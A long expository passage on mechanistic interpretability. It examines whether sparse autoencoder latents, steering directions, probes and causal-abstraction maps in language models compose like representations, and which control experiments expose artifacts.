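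The comparison might still favour the SAE, because removing or keeping a latent leaves its contribution at either zero or full strength, while removing or keeping mixtures can leave it at other strengths. In the example with three mixtures, keeping only the first leaves $\delta_2$ at minus a third of its full strength, and keeping the first two leaves $\delta_1$ at four thirds. A latent's strength can't be negative, so some rotated combinations may produce activations unlike any the model has in ordinary text, and the model's response to them could be less regular.

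Even with the SAE directions, interactions were large enough to matter for some purposes. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the unseen subsets. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents raised it in every setting, from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-way terms instead was less effective in all 18 settings, so the improvement came from the pairs and not just from having more terms.

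### Steering with several features

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added directions instead of removing them. They used 16 SAE features for Llama-3.1 8B that earlier researchers had selected because their activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They added each feature's direction at a different layer with a fixed strength, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 combinations. They estimated each direction's separate effect from half of the combinations and tested the estimates on the other half.

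The features' separate effects explained only about a third of the variance in accuracy (a residual of 0.64), and rank fidelity was 0.59. Including pairs of features lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity to 0.78. A researcher who chose features by their separate effects would therefore often pick a poor combination.

The steering test differs from the removal test in several ways that could explain the larger residual. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that reach layer 30, where another direction is added. The added directions may also represent content unrelated to the prompt, whereas the removal test only removes contributions that are already present.

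Measuring accuracy can make directions seem to interact even when their effects on the right answer's score simply add, because a question counts as correct only if the right answer scores highest. Suppose the right answer is 4 points behind the top answer, and each of two directions raises its score by 3. Neither direction alone changes the model's answer, but both together do. Measuring the right answer's score instead would avoid this problem.

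The residual also depends on the number of features. In a smaller run, it was 0.26 with six features, which form 15 pairs that could interact, and 0.79 with 20 features, which form 190.

Including pairs also didn't help on every subject. For law questions, it raised the residual from 0.77 to 0.93. The model with pairs has 137 parameters, so it can overfit the combinations used to estimate them.

### Active sets and effects

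The results on adjectives and on additive effects are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Bolik and colleagues compare which latents are active in two prompts, but not how those latents affect the output. Ma and colleagues start from the latents that are active in one prompt, so the 16 they study would not include a latent that an adjective had turned off.

Suppose "shovel" activates latents A, B, C and D, while "yellow shovel" activates A, B, E and F. Adding the adjective turns off half of the noun's latents, but the effects of the four active latents could still add up exactly in each prompt. Alternatively, all four of the noun's latents could stay active but interact strongly with the new ones. So passing a test of whether latents stay active doesn't imply passing a test of whether their effects add up, or vice versa.

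The argument from composition to representation assumes that a latent has the same effect in different prompts, which neither test checks. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for the next token. They had enough data on 10,632 latents selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Only 25 of these changed the scores in a consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied but with some simpler structure, usually along a few dimensions.

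A latent can play the same role in different prompts even if its effect varies. Hoang and colleagues also studied latents that support tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. If such a latent helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing it should affect different words in each. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly argued that "good" contributes the same meaning to different phrases.

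But these results limit what low additivity residuals can establish, because Ma and colleagues estimated a new set of effects for every prompt and predicted the effects of new subsets of latents only within that prompt. A test that covered new sentences as well as new combinations could estimate the latents' effects in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow bucket", then use them to predict the model's output for "This is a yellow shovel". In this test, a lost latent would matter only to the extent that losing it changed the output.

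## Codes that compose without representing

Artifacts pass some tests of composition nearly every time, either because the mathematics guarantees it or because the researcher's method builds in the result. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on something they know isn't a representation, but the right comparison depends on which artifact they suspect.

### Small changes nearly always add

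When Ma and colleagues halved their interventions, the effects of the latents usually came closer to adding up. Calculus predicts this for almost any directions. Let $g(h)$ be one of the model's outputs, such as the score for a particular next token, as a function of the activation $h$ at one layer. If $g$ is smooth, adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the output by

$$g(h+\alpha v) - g(h) = \alpha\,\nabla g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v + \dots$$

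Here $\nabla g$ lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the first-order terms simply add, so the interaction comes from the second-order terms:

$$\Delta \approx \alpha^2\, u^\top H v$$

Halving the strength therefore roughly halves the effects but quarters the interaction. Suppose that at strength 1 each vector raises the score by 2 and the interaction is 1, which is 25% of the summed effects. At strength 0.1, each vector raises the score by about 0.2 and the interaction is about 0.01, or 2.5% of the sum. The calculation is the same whatever $u$ and $v$ stand for. A step that sets negative values to zero isn't smooth at zero, but it is linear on either side, so small changes that don't cross zero add exactly.

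People who want to control a model can take advantage of this. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that a linear approximation stays valid for small interventions because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the change. Kunda and colleagues used a first-order expansion to justify summing their steering vectors, with an error bound that depends on the second derivatives. But passing a compositionality test at low strength is almost no evidence that a code is a representation. The third premise of the argument, that a stored association gives no prediction about new combinations, fails at low strength because every direction gives the same correct prediction, that the effects will add.

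Repeating the test with a pair of random directions of the same length isn't a fair control for two codes with large effects, because a random direction usually has almost no effect. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measures how much an intervention along a direction affects a model's choice of next word, and uses this to compare methods for finding directions. On a test of gender agreement with a small Pythia model, the best method's direction scored 5.64 and a random one scored 0.03.

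A better control uses arbitrary directions that affect the output about as much as the codes do. Ma and colleagues' rotated directions come close, because they are mixtures of latents that already contribute to the activation.

Directions with equal effects can still differ a lot in curvature. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines the second derivatives for steering vectors and finds a few "sharp" directions along which tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. These directions accounted for only 1 to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector's direction (cosine similarity above 0.974) but typically cut its curvature to a quarter. A code could therefore add well simply because it avoids the sharp directions, and a control with only one or two arbitrary directions could miss this. Passing the test becomes interesting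 if the codes still add at strengths where most arbitrary directions with similar effects no longer do.

### King minus man plus woman

The best-known example of adding codes comes from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors learned from ordinary text seemed to support arithmetic. If one took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", the nearest word was "queen". It looked as if the vectors had separate parts for royalty and gender.

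The standard search, however, didn't allow any of the three input words as an answer. Tal Linzen showed in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016) that without this rule the nearest word was usually one of the inputs, often the one in the position of "king". Linzen also tried adding the offset (woman minus man) backwards and leaving it out. For some relations, such as singular and plural nouns, leaving it out and taking the nearest neighbour of the word in the position of "king" worked well.

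The rule that excludes "king" can be enough on its own to produce the answer "queen". Suppose "queen" is at distance 1 from "king", every other word is at distance 2 or more from "king", and the offset has length 0.3. Adding the offset to "king" gives a point 0.3 from "king", at most 1.3 from "queen", and at least 1.7 from any other word. The nearest word is "king", so excluding it makes the answer "queen", whatever direction the offset points in.

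Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li similarly found in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that success depended heavily on how close the words already were. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot examined how the rule against returning input words affected research on bias. A search for the word that is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man" could return "nurse" but never "doctor", because "doctor" was one of the inputs. When they removed the restriction, the answer was often "doctor".

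The offsets did better than the nearest neighbour for some relations, so they aren't meaningless. But a stored association between "king" and "queen" is enough to pass the original test, so the third premise fails here too. The same can happen with any test that narrows the possible answers, such as Leask and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where the wrong options are random latents.

The control is to allow every answer and reverse the offset, drop it, or replace it with a random vector of the same length. If "queen" comes up about as often in these versions as with the real offset, the offset contributed nothing. The original result counts only if the real offset does clearly better than all three.

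### Exclusive-or directions

A probe can also read combinations that a model has no apparent reason to compute. Suppose a model adds one vector to an activation when a statement begins with "Alice:" and another when it contains "not". The four possible cases then lie at the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear probe can read whether both properties hold, or whether at least one does, without further computation by the model. Of the 16 yes–no functions of two properties, a linear probe can't read only exclusive-or (exactly one of the two holds) and its opposite, because they group opposite corners together. On these two, a linear probe can get at most three corners right, which is 75% accuracy if the four cases are equally common.

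A probe that detects "red and square" is therefore no evidence that the model has combined the two concepts, at least if each is either fully present or absent. Exclusive-or seems like a much better test because it requires an interaction between the two codes.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, the safety researcher Sam Marks (2024) tested a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that models often make exclusive-ors readable. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to refute it. He used statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly. It could do the same for other odd pairs, such as whether a text ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

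Marks also shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still read the single properties, but the probe for their exclusive-or no longer beat 75% accuracy. So the result depends at least partly on training, and a comparison with a randomised network wouldn't have exposed it as an artifact. But this doesn't show that the model uses the exclusive-or.

Several people who replied to Marks suggested that the exclusive-or is a by-product. A model may compute one property slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because some attention heads carry information about both. If the code for "not" is $n$ in Bob's statements and $n + \epsilon$ in Alice's, the interaction is $\epsilon$, and a probe can find it even if $\epsilon$ is very short, as long as there is little noise in that direction. Shah expected such derived features to be fainter than basic ones. This fits what Marks saw.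 The single properties appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied small networks trained to compute "and" for every pair of many inputs, with fewer neurons than pairs. In a post on the same model, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND*, Newgas explains that each neuron mixed all the inputs, and that different weighted sums of the same neurons could produce any function of a pair. A network trained to compute "and" therefore also makes exclusive-or readable, though it doesn't use it. Reading out "and" worked nearly as well with random first-layer weights as with trained ones. Newgas adds that reading out exclusive-or takes larger weights than reading out a single property, so probes that favour small weights should mostly not pick it up.

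The effect has limits. One reply reported only 75% accuracy on the exclusive-or of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Another found that Pythia-70m beat 75% only at the last layer and one stage of training. A third gave a proof that no model can make all the exclusive-ors of many properties readable, because $n$ properties would require at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, which is too few for 25 properties.

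The argument from composition assumes that the model uses the code, and a probe doesn't show that it does. Also, no one predicted the exclusive-or direction from the directions for "Alice" and "not". The probe learned it from all four combinations, with none held out. Holding one out wouldn't work either. Without the statements that contain both "Alice" and "not", exclusive-or gives the same labels as "or", so nothing in the training data indicates which one the probe should learn.

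*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a simpler check that applies to any probe, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and measure how well a probe learns the labels. A high score means the probe can memorise words, so its score on the real concept may be weak evidence that the model represents it. But a low score doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

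To find out whether a model uses a code, researchers have to intervene on the code. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for truth in a version of Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and ranks them by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's behaviour. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

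The equivalent test for an exclusive-or would remove its direction, keep the directions for the two single properties, and give the model a task that depends on whether exactly one of the properties holds. The exclusive-or counts as a representation if the model then does worse at this task but not at tasks that need only one property, and if removing a random direction with the same amount of variation has less effect.

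### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomised language models and found that labels for the resulting latents often scored about as well as labels for latents from trained models. This is probably because a randomised network still passes along which token it received.

A further control by Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave a trained model a new random vector for a token every time the token appeared. Label scores fell to about chance, whereas a randomised network that kept one vector per token still scored well. They also measured each latent's complexity as the entropy of the tokens on which it fires, which is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in randomised ones.

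Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random SAEs also matched fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72) on causal editing, a test of whether researchers can use latents to change the model's behaviour precisely. So interventions can succeed even when the dictionary is largely random.

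Neither group tested composition. They evaluated individual latents, whole reconstructions, or single edits, but not whether the combined effect of two latents follows from their separate effects.

A randomised network might well pass such a test. A latent that fires on the token "shovel" would probably still fire when the token follows "yellow", "heavy" or another adjective. A randomised network could even beat a trained one on Bolik and colleagues' measure of lost latents, because context changes the activation more usefully in the trained network. Unlike a table of phrases, the "shovel" latent would give correct predictions about new phrases, but it would be a code for a token and have nothing to do with shovels, so the third premise fails here too.

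A related claim about geometry has the same problem. Kiho Park and colleagues reported that the categories in a language model form regular shapes called polytopes in its representation space. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random concepts follow the same geometry. This is expected because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so any four random unit vectors are all about $\sqrt{2}$ apart and form an almost regular tetrahedron, whatever they stand for.

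The control for latents is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with randomised weights, including training the SAE and choosing which latents to test. If those latents combine as well as the ones from the trained network, passing the test isn't evidence of anything the model learned. If they don't, replacing "shovel" with "spade" would still be worthwhile, since a latent for the token should stop firing and a latent for the tool should keep firing.

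### Flexible alignment maps

In causal abstraction, researchers look for a whole algorithm inside a network instead of a single code. They propose a set of variables, match each one to part of the network's activations, and check whether changing that part has the effect that changing the variable would have in the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on this prompt and on another with the names in the opposite order. An alignment map $\phi$ converts the activations from both runs into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable.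 The researcher copies those coordinates from the second prompt to the first, converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations at every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly speaking, $\phi$ can then identify the input, look up what the algorithm would answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer.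 The lookup table is in $\phi$, much as Zadrozny's construction puts one in the meanings of words.

In the experiments, randomly initialised Pythia models matched the algorithm for Juana and Kristi perfectly under a flexible map, although they couldn't do the task. So a perfect match is possible even when the network doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that it solve the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's performance.

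Sutter and colleagues got these scores on prompts they hadn't used to train the map, so holding out examples didn't expose the problem. But the training and test prompts used the same names, and the map failed when the researchers gave the test prompts a separate set. To rule out this artifact, a researcher has to hold out the parts themselves, in this case the names, as well as particular sentences that contain them.

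In this case the second premise fails. Researchers correctly predicted the outcome of each intervention, but the predictions worked because of what the map had learned, not because of any part of the network.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions helps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the choice. Some concepts may not have a linear code. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the map may have learned part of the solution itself.

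*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts that a network matched by a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network, but denies that this explains much. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to these questions are the same. If the child is using a general algorithm, the algorithm should also work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness at best represented sameness of faces.

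Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that this standard can be met. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables in language models, and the results helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A match between a network and an algorithm should count only if the map keeps working on names or currencies that were not in its training data, and equally flexible maps fail on an untrained network.

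### Which control to use

The table lists the controls by the artifact they can expose.

| What can pass | Control | When a pass counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any small change to the activations | Many arbitrary directions with similar effects, at increasing strengths | The codes still add where most of the arbitrary directions don't |
| An answer that the scoring rules favour | All answers allowed, with the added vector randomised, reversed or left out | The real vector does clearly better than these versions |
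| A readable combination that the model doesn't use | Removal of the direction for the combination, and of a random direction | Only the first removal harms a task that needs the combination |
| A code for a single token | The whole procedure on a randomised network, and synonyms in the trained one | The randomised network fails and the code also works for synonyms |
| A match that the alignment map creates | New parts, and maps of the same kind for an untrained network | The map works on the new parts, and maps for the untrained network fail |

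Controls can also measure how often artifacts pass, which would otherwise have to be guessed when calculating the odds that a code is a representation. Suppose representations pass a test 80% of the time. If 40 out of 50 random directions also pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If none of the 50 pass, their true pass rate is probably below 6%, and a pass multiplies the odds by at least $0.8/0.06 \approx 13$. These results apply only to the kind of artifact that the control imitates. For example, testing 50 random directions doesn't show how often a direction for accented letters would pass a test for French.

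## Representations that fail to compose

Guppies are typical pet fish, but they are neither typical pets nor typical fish. So knowing what pets and fish are usually like isn't enough to work out what pet fish are usually like. Yet most people have all three concepts, which is a problem for the claim that representations of concepts have to compose. The claim may be too strong, but it's also possible that concepts aren't represented by typical examples, or that typical examples combine by some other rule. A researcher whose code fails in a new combination has to choose among the same three explanations.

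### The pet fish debate

Early attempts to combine prototypes used fuzzy logic, in which an object belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Under this approach, an object can't be a better example of a striped apple than of an apple. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.4 and a fish to degree 0.6, it can be a pet fish to degree 0.4 at most, even though guppies are among the best examples of pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised problems of this kind in 1981.

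Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blame many of these problems on fuzzy logic and replace it with supervaluation, which takes into account every reasonable way to make a vague word precise. This does not remove the limit on striped apples. They also distinguish concepts whose prototype determines what falls under them from concepts for which typicality and membership are independent. "Fish" is plausibly of the second kind, since a guppy is just as much a fish as a trout is. If "pet" is too, then only typicality fails to compose, while membership composes perfectly because pet fish are exactly the things that are both pets and fish.

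Kamp and Partee hoped that prototypes would be one of several properties that together support composition. In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore reply that the problems are insuperable "in even the most trivial sorts of examples". Fodor argues, in a text that a blog reposted as *104 prototypes and compositionality* (2008), that if prototypes compose at all, they do so only because concepts are also something other than prototypes. For example, one could try to rescue prototypes by comparing an apple's stripes with those on other striped apples instead of those on zebras, but this requires already knowing which things are striped apples.

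Fodor makes the same point about the ability to recognise things. Someone might see at a glance that poodles and kittens are pets but be unable to recognise even a goldfish as a pet fish. Probes may fail in the same way because they are recognisers trained on examples. A pet probe trained on dogs and cats and a fish probe trained on trout and cod might both give low readings for a guppy, even if the model treats it as both a pet and a fish. Adding unusual pets and fish to the training examples would help show whether the failure lies in the probes or the model.

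Many prototype theorists have responded by weakening the requirement. In one experiment, people listed "idealistic" as a typical feature of Harvard-educated carpenters, but not of carpenters or of Harvard-educated people, so they seem to have used general knowledge. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that people normally combine prototypes with the help of their general beliefs, and combine them strictly only when they have no relevant beliefs. On this view, having a concept requires being able to compose it, but not composing it every time.

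Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, objects that theories of this kind allow too much. If general knowledge could freely change meanings, "Mary stopped the apple" should be able to mean that she stopped eating it, which is usually the most relevant reading. It can't mean that. Del Pinal instead keeps two constraints:

- Every feature of the combined prototype must come from the prototype of one of its parts.
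- The same operation must apply to every phrase of the same type.

For "purple apple", the operation replaces the apple's usual colour with purple, gives colour more weight and leaves the other features alone. Context can affect the result only by selecting from what each word already stores. In a conversation about pets, for instance, "fish" brings to mind a small ornamental fish. People in one experiment listed spiked tyres as a feature of an "arctic bicycle", but Del Pinal attributes this to slower reasoning that starts after the words have combined. They had no tight time limit, and most took several minutes.

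Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely various sentences were to be true. The average rating was 8.3 for "Ducks have webbed feet", 7.7 for the same claim about quacking ducks, 7.0 for baby ducks and 6.5 for Peruvian baby ducks. Being Peruvian has nothing to do with a duck's feet, so the ratings should be about equal if the longer phrases simply inherited the features of "duck". Del Pinal suggests that people assume an adjective is there for a reason, and that they are less sure what is typical of an unusual kind of duck.

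Whatever explains the decline, these people certainly had the concept of a duck. A noun similarly loses latents when adjectives come before it. Human concepts would also fail a test that allowed no loss.

### Idioms and fake guns

People who know that "kick the bucket" means to die still have the concept of a bucket. They have learned the meaning of the whole phrase by association, so if a model's code for buckets has no effect when the model processes the idiom, that isn't evidence against the code. It would be more worrying if the code made the model mention literal buckets when the idiom was used to mean dying.

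Idioms show that composition isn't necessary in phrases that speakers have memorised whole. Researchers can allow for this by excluding phrases listed in a dictionary of idioms before they run the test. If they call a phrase an idiom only because a code failed on it, they can explain away any failure.

Unlike a yellow shovel, which is still a shovel, a fake gun isn't a gun. Linguists call adjectives like "fake" privative. "Fake gun" isn't an idiom, because "fake" has a similar effect on "passport" and "diamond". A model that understands "fake gun" should stop predicting that the object can fire bullets, so it will fail a test that requires the noun's code to survive intact after every adjective.

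*The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language* (Del Pinal, 2015) divides most word meanings into components that determine what the word applies to and components that don't. "Fake" could then change some components and leave others alone, for example by keeping a gun's typical appearance and removing its function. This is still a general rule, because it also predicts that a fake passport looks official but isn't valid for travel. "Fake gun" is therefore a counterexample to combining meanings by union of features or by plain addition, but not to composition in general.

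### Days on a circle

The same is true of the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle. If $k$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, an idealised version puts day $k$ at

$$c(k) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

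Adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points at Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long as either. This sum has no obvious use. Rotation is more useful. Turning the circle of days by a seventh of a full turn moves every day forward by one, and turning it by two sevenths moves every day forward by two, taking Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday.

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, the models answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this moved the model's scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.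 Tests with points inside and outside the circle implied that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

The position on the circle therefore carries information about the day, the model uses it, and a wrong position leads to the answer for the wrong day. This is enough to make the position a representation, even though adding the codes for two days doesn't give a useful result. But these interventions changed only the starting day, so they don't show that the model reaches its answer by rotating.

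Addition may still be right for other combinations. Engels and colleagues assume that the two-dimensional vector for the day adds to the vectors for everything else in the activation. Monday could then combine with "French" by addition and with "two days later" by rotation. Having a concept doesn't require using one rule for all its combinations, but a researcher needs to know which rule applies to each kind of combination.

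### Adding interactions to the dictionary

If some concepts combine by multiplication, an SAE that only adds directions will describe them badly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder use products of the latents' strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \dots$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $a_i$ is its direction, and $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction that appears only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The dots stand for similar terms involving triples. The main example is "Starbucks", where latents for "star" and "coffee" are active together and the extra direction is supposed to represent the company.

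They compared this design with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. When they used a single latent to classify texts, for example by topic or language, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 8 points higher with the new design, with gains from 0.7 to 12.3 points across the 12 comparisons. The new latents are evidently easier to use as labels.

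It's less clear that the interaction terms describe how the model combines concepts. PolySAE's reconstruction error was slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three, even though the terms could have made the reconstructions more accurate, since a PolySAE with those terms set to zero is an ordinary SAE. The strength of an interaction has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents occur together, and Koromilas and colleagues conclude from this that the terms capture composition instead of frequency. But random interaction terms would have almost no correlation with frequency either.

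A language model rated 70,000 pairs of latents with noticeable interactions, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the concept the pair suggests. Ratings for randomly chosen pairs would help show how impressive that is.

The steering test pushed GPT-2 towards a combined concept by adding the directions of two PolySAE latents, $a_i + a_j$, without the interaction term. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model mention the Keystone XL pipeline, while the directions from an ordinary SAE made it mention the Trans Mountain pipeline. The PolySAE directions did better than the ordinary ones for 21 of 27 concepts. This suggests that training with interaction terms produces better directions, and that these often combine well enough by addition.

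"Starbucks" is also a strange example of composition. Nothing about stars and coffee implies a company with that name, and nothing about height implies the open sea in "high seas". A decoder with a separate direction for every pair of latents could store each such fact separately, though 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs. Koromilas and colleagues instead build the pair terms from a small set of shared directions, typically 64, which makes it possible to test for composition. One could remove every text in which two particular latents are active together, train the SAE on the rest, and check whether the shared directions predict the activation for the missing pair.

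### Good codes and bad readers

GPT-2 also represents the weekdays in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. So a network can have a well-organised code and still lack a mechanism for combining it with anything.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) provide a more controlled example in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers and a decoder redraws the picture from them. Some of the networks were highly disentangled, meaning they used separate numbers for properties such as shape and position. The training pictures included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right.

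None of the networks could draw a square on the right, however disentangled they were. The more disentangled ones tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that position. All the networks passed an easier test that left out only one of 243 combinations of all five properties, probably because they had trained on very similar pictures.

Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true shape, size, rotation and position as separate numbers. It still failed to draw the missing combination. The code was perfect by design, so it could not have caused the failure. The decoder had learned to use the numbers for shape and position in training, but not in a way that carried over to the new pair. This result shows that a representation's behaviour in combination depends on whatever reads it, and it is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a representation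 must work in new combinations.

The reader may not have been the only problem in the ordinary networks. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) looked at where the encoder put unseen combinations, such as squares on the right. Even in networks that had separated shape and position almost perfectly on the training pictures, the encoder represented these squares with numbers that overlapped with those for familiar pictures. The codes had looked like independent parts only because the researchers had measured them on familiar combinations, so the composition test correctly rejected them.

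Classifiers that read such codes can fail just as badly. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports how often a classifier identified both the shape and the size of an object from one network's code. On three sets of pictures, it was right 89%, almost 100% and 91% of the time when the test pictures were a random sample, but 0%, 15% and 2% of the time when they showed unseen combinations of familiar shapes and sizes.

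Later results are mixed. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) trained vision transformers on pictures in which each shape appeared in only two colours, and found that networks with more disentangled codes consistently did better on new stimuli. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that encoding factors separately often isn't enough for compositional generalisation, but that networks generalise from little data if their design or training forces them to render each factor in the output. This fits the idea that later processing has to keep the factors separate too. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

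### Generalising with an untidy code

Networks can also succeed on new combinations with a code that scores badly on compositionality, as some did in Andreas's communication game. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues studied this systematically in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020). In their version of the game, the speaker described a single object with two to four attributes, and the researchers set aside 10% of the possible objects for testing.

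One of their measures checks whether each position in the message is about a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$ of an $n$-symbol message, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the attributes it carries the most and second most information about. English phrases such as "yellow triangle" would score highly, because the first word gives the colour and the second gives the shape.

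In a setting with 100 values for each of two attributes, languages that were over 98% accurate on new combinations had composition scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Across 141 settings, accuracy was significantly correlated with at least one of three measures of composition in only four. With three tests per setting at the 1% level, chance would produce about that many. Most settings had at most ten successful runs, though, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

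Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. New listeners also learned the more compositional languages faster. So composition by position was usually enough for a language to generalise in this game, but it wasn't necessary.

But a code with a low score can still compose, by a rule that the measure wasn't designed to detect. Suppose five colours and five shapes are each numbered from 0 to 4. For colour $a$ and shape $b$, a speaker sends the two symbols $a + b$ and $a + 2b$, starting again from 0 after 4. Neither symbol alone gives any information about the colour or the shape, so the score is zero. But a listener can subtract the first symbol from the second to get the shape, then subtract the shape from the first symbol to get the colour. This works for all 25 combinations, including any that the listener has never encountered.

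*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reports that non-compositional languages generalise as well as or better than compositional ones on some tasks. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) takes the other side. Part of the disagreement may be about which rules count as compositional.

### Fixing the rule before the test

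The weekdays and the numbered colours show that "you used the wrong rule" can be a good reply to a failed test. But a defender who can always make that reply will never have to give up a code. Suppose 80% of representations and 20% of artifacts pass when the rule is chosen in advance. A pass then multiplies the odds that a code is a representation by 4, as before. If the defender can try five unrelated rules after seeing the results, an artifact will pass at least one of them $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ of the time. Even if representations then always passed, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

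Researchers should therefore settle the rule before running the test. They should state which combinations it covers, which are exceptions (such as idioms and privative adjectives), what operation it uses, where in the network they will measure the result, and how accurate the prediction has to be. Del Pinal's two constraints are a useful guide to what the rule may contain. The prediction should use only the codes for the parts, and the operation should be the same for every combination of a given type.

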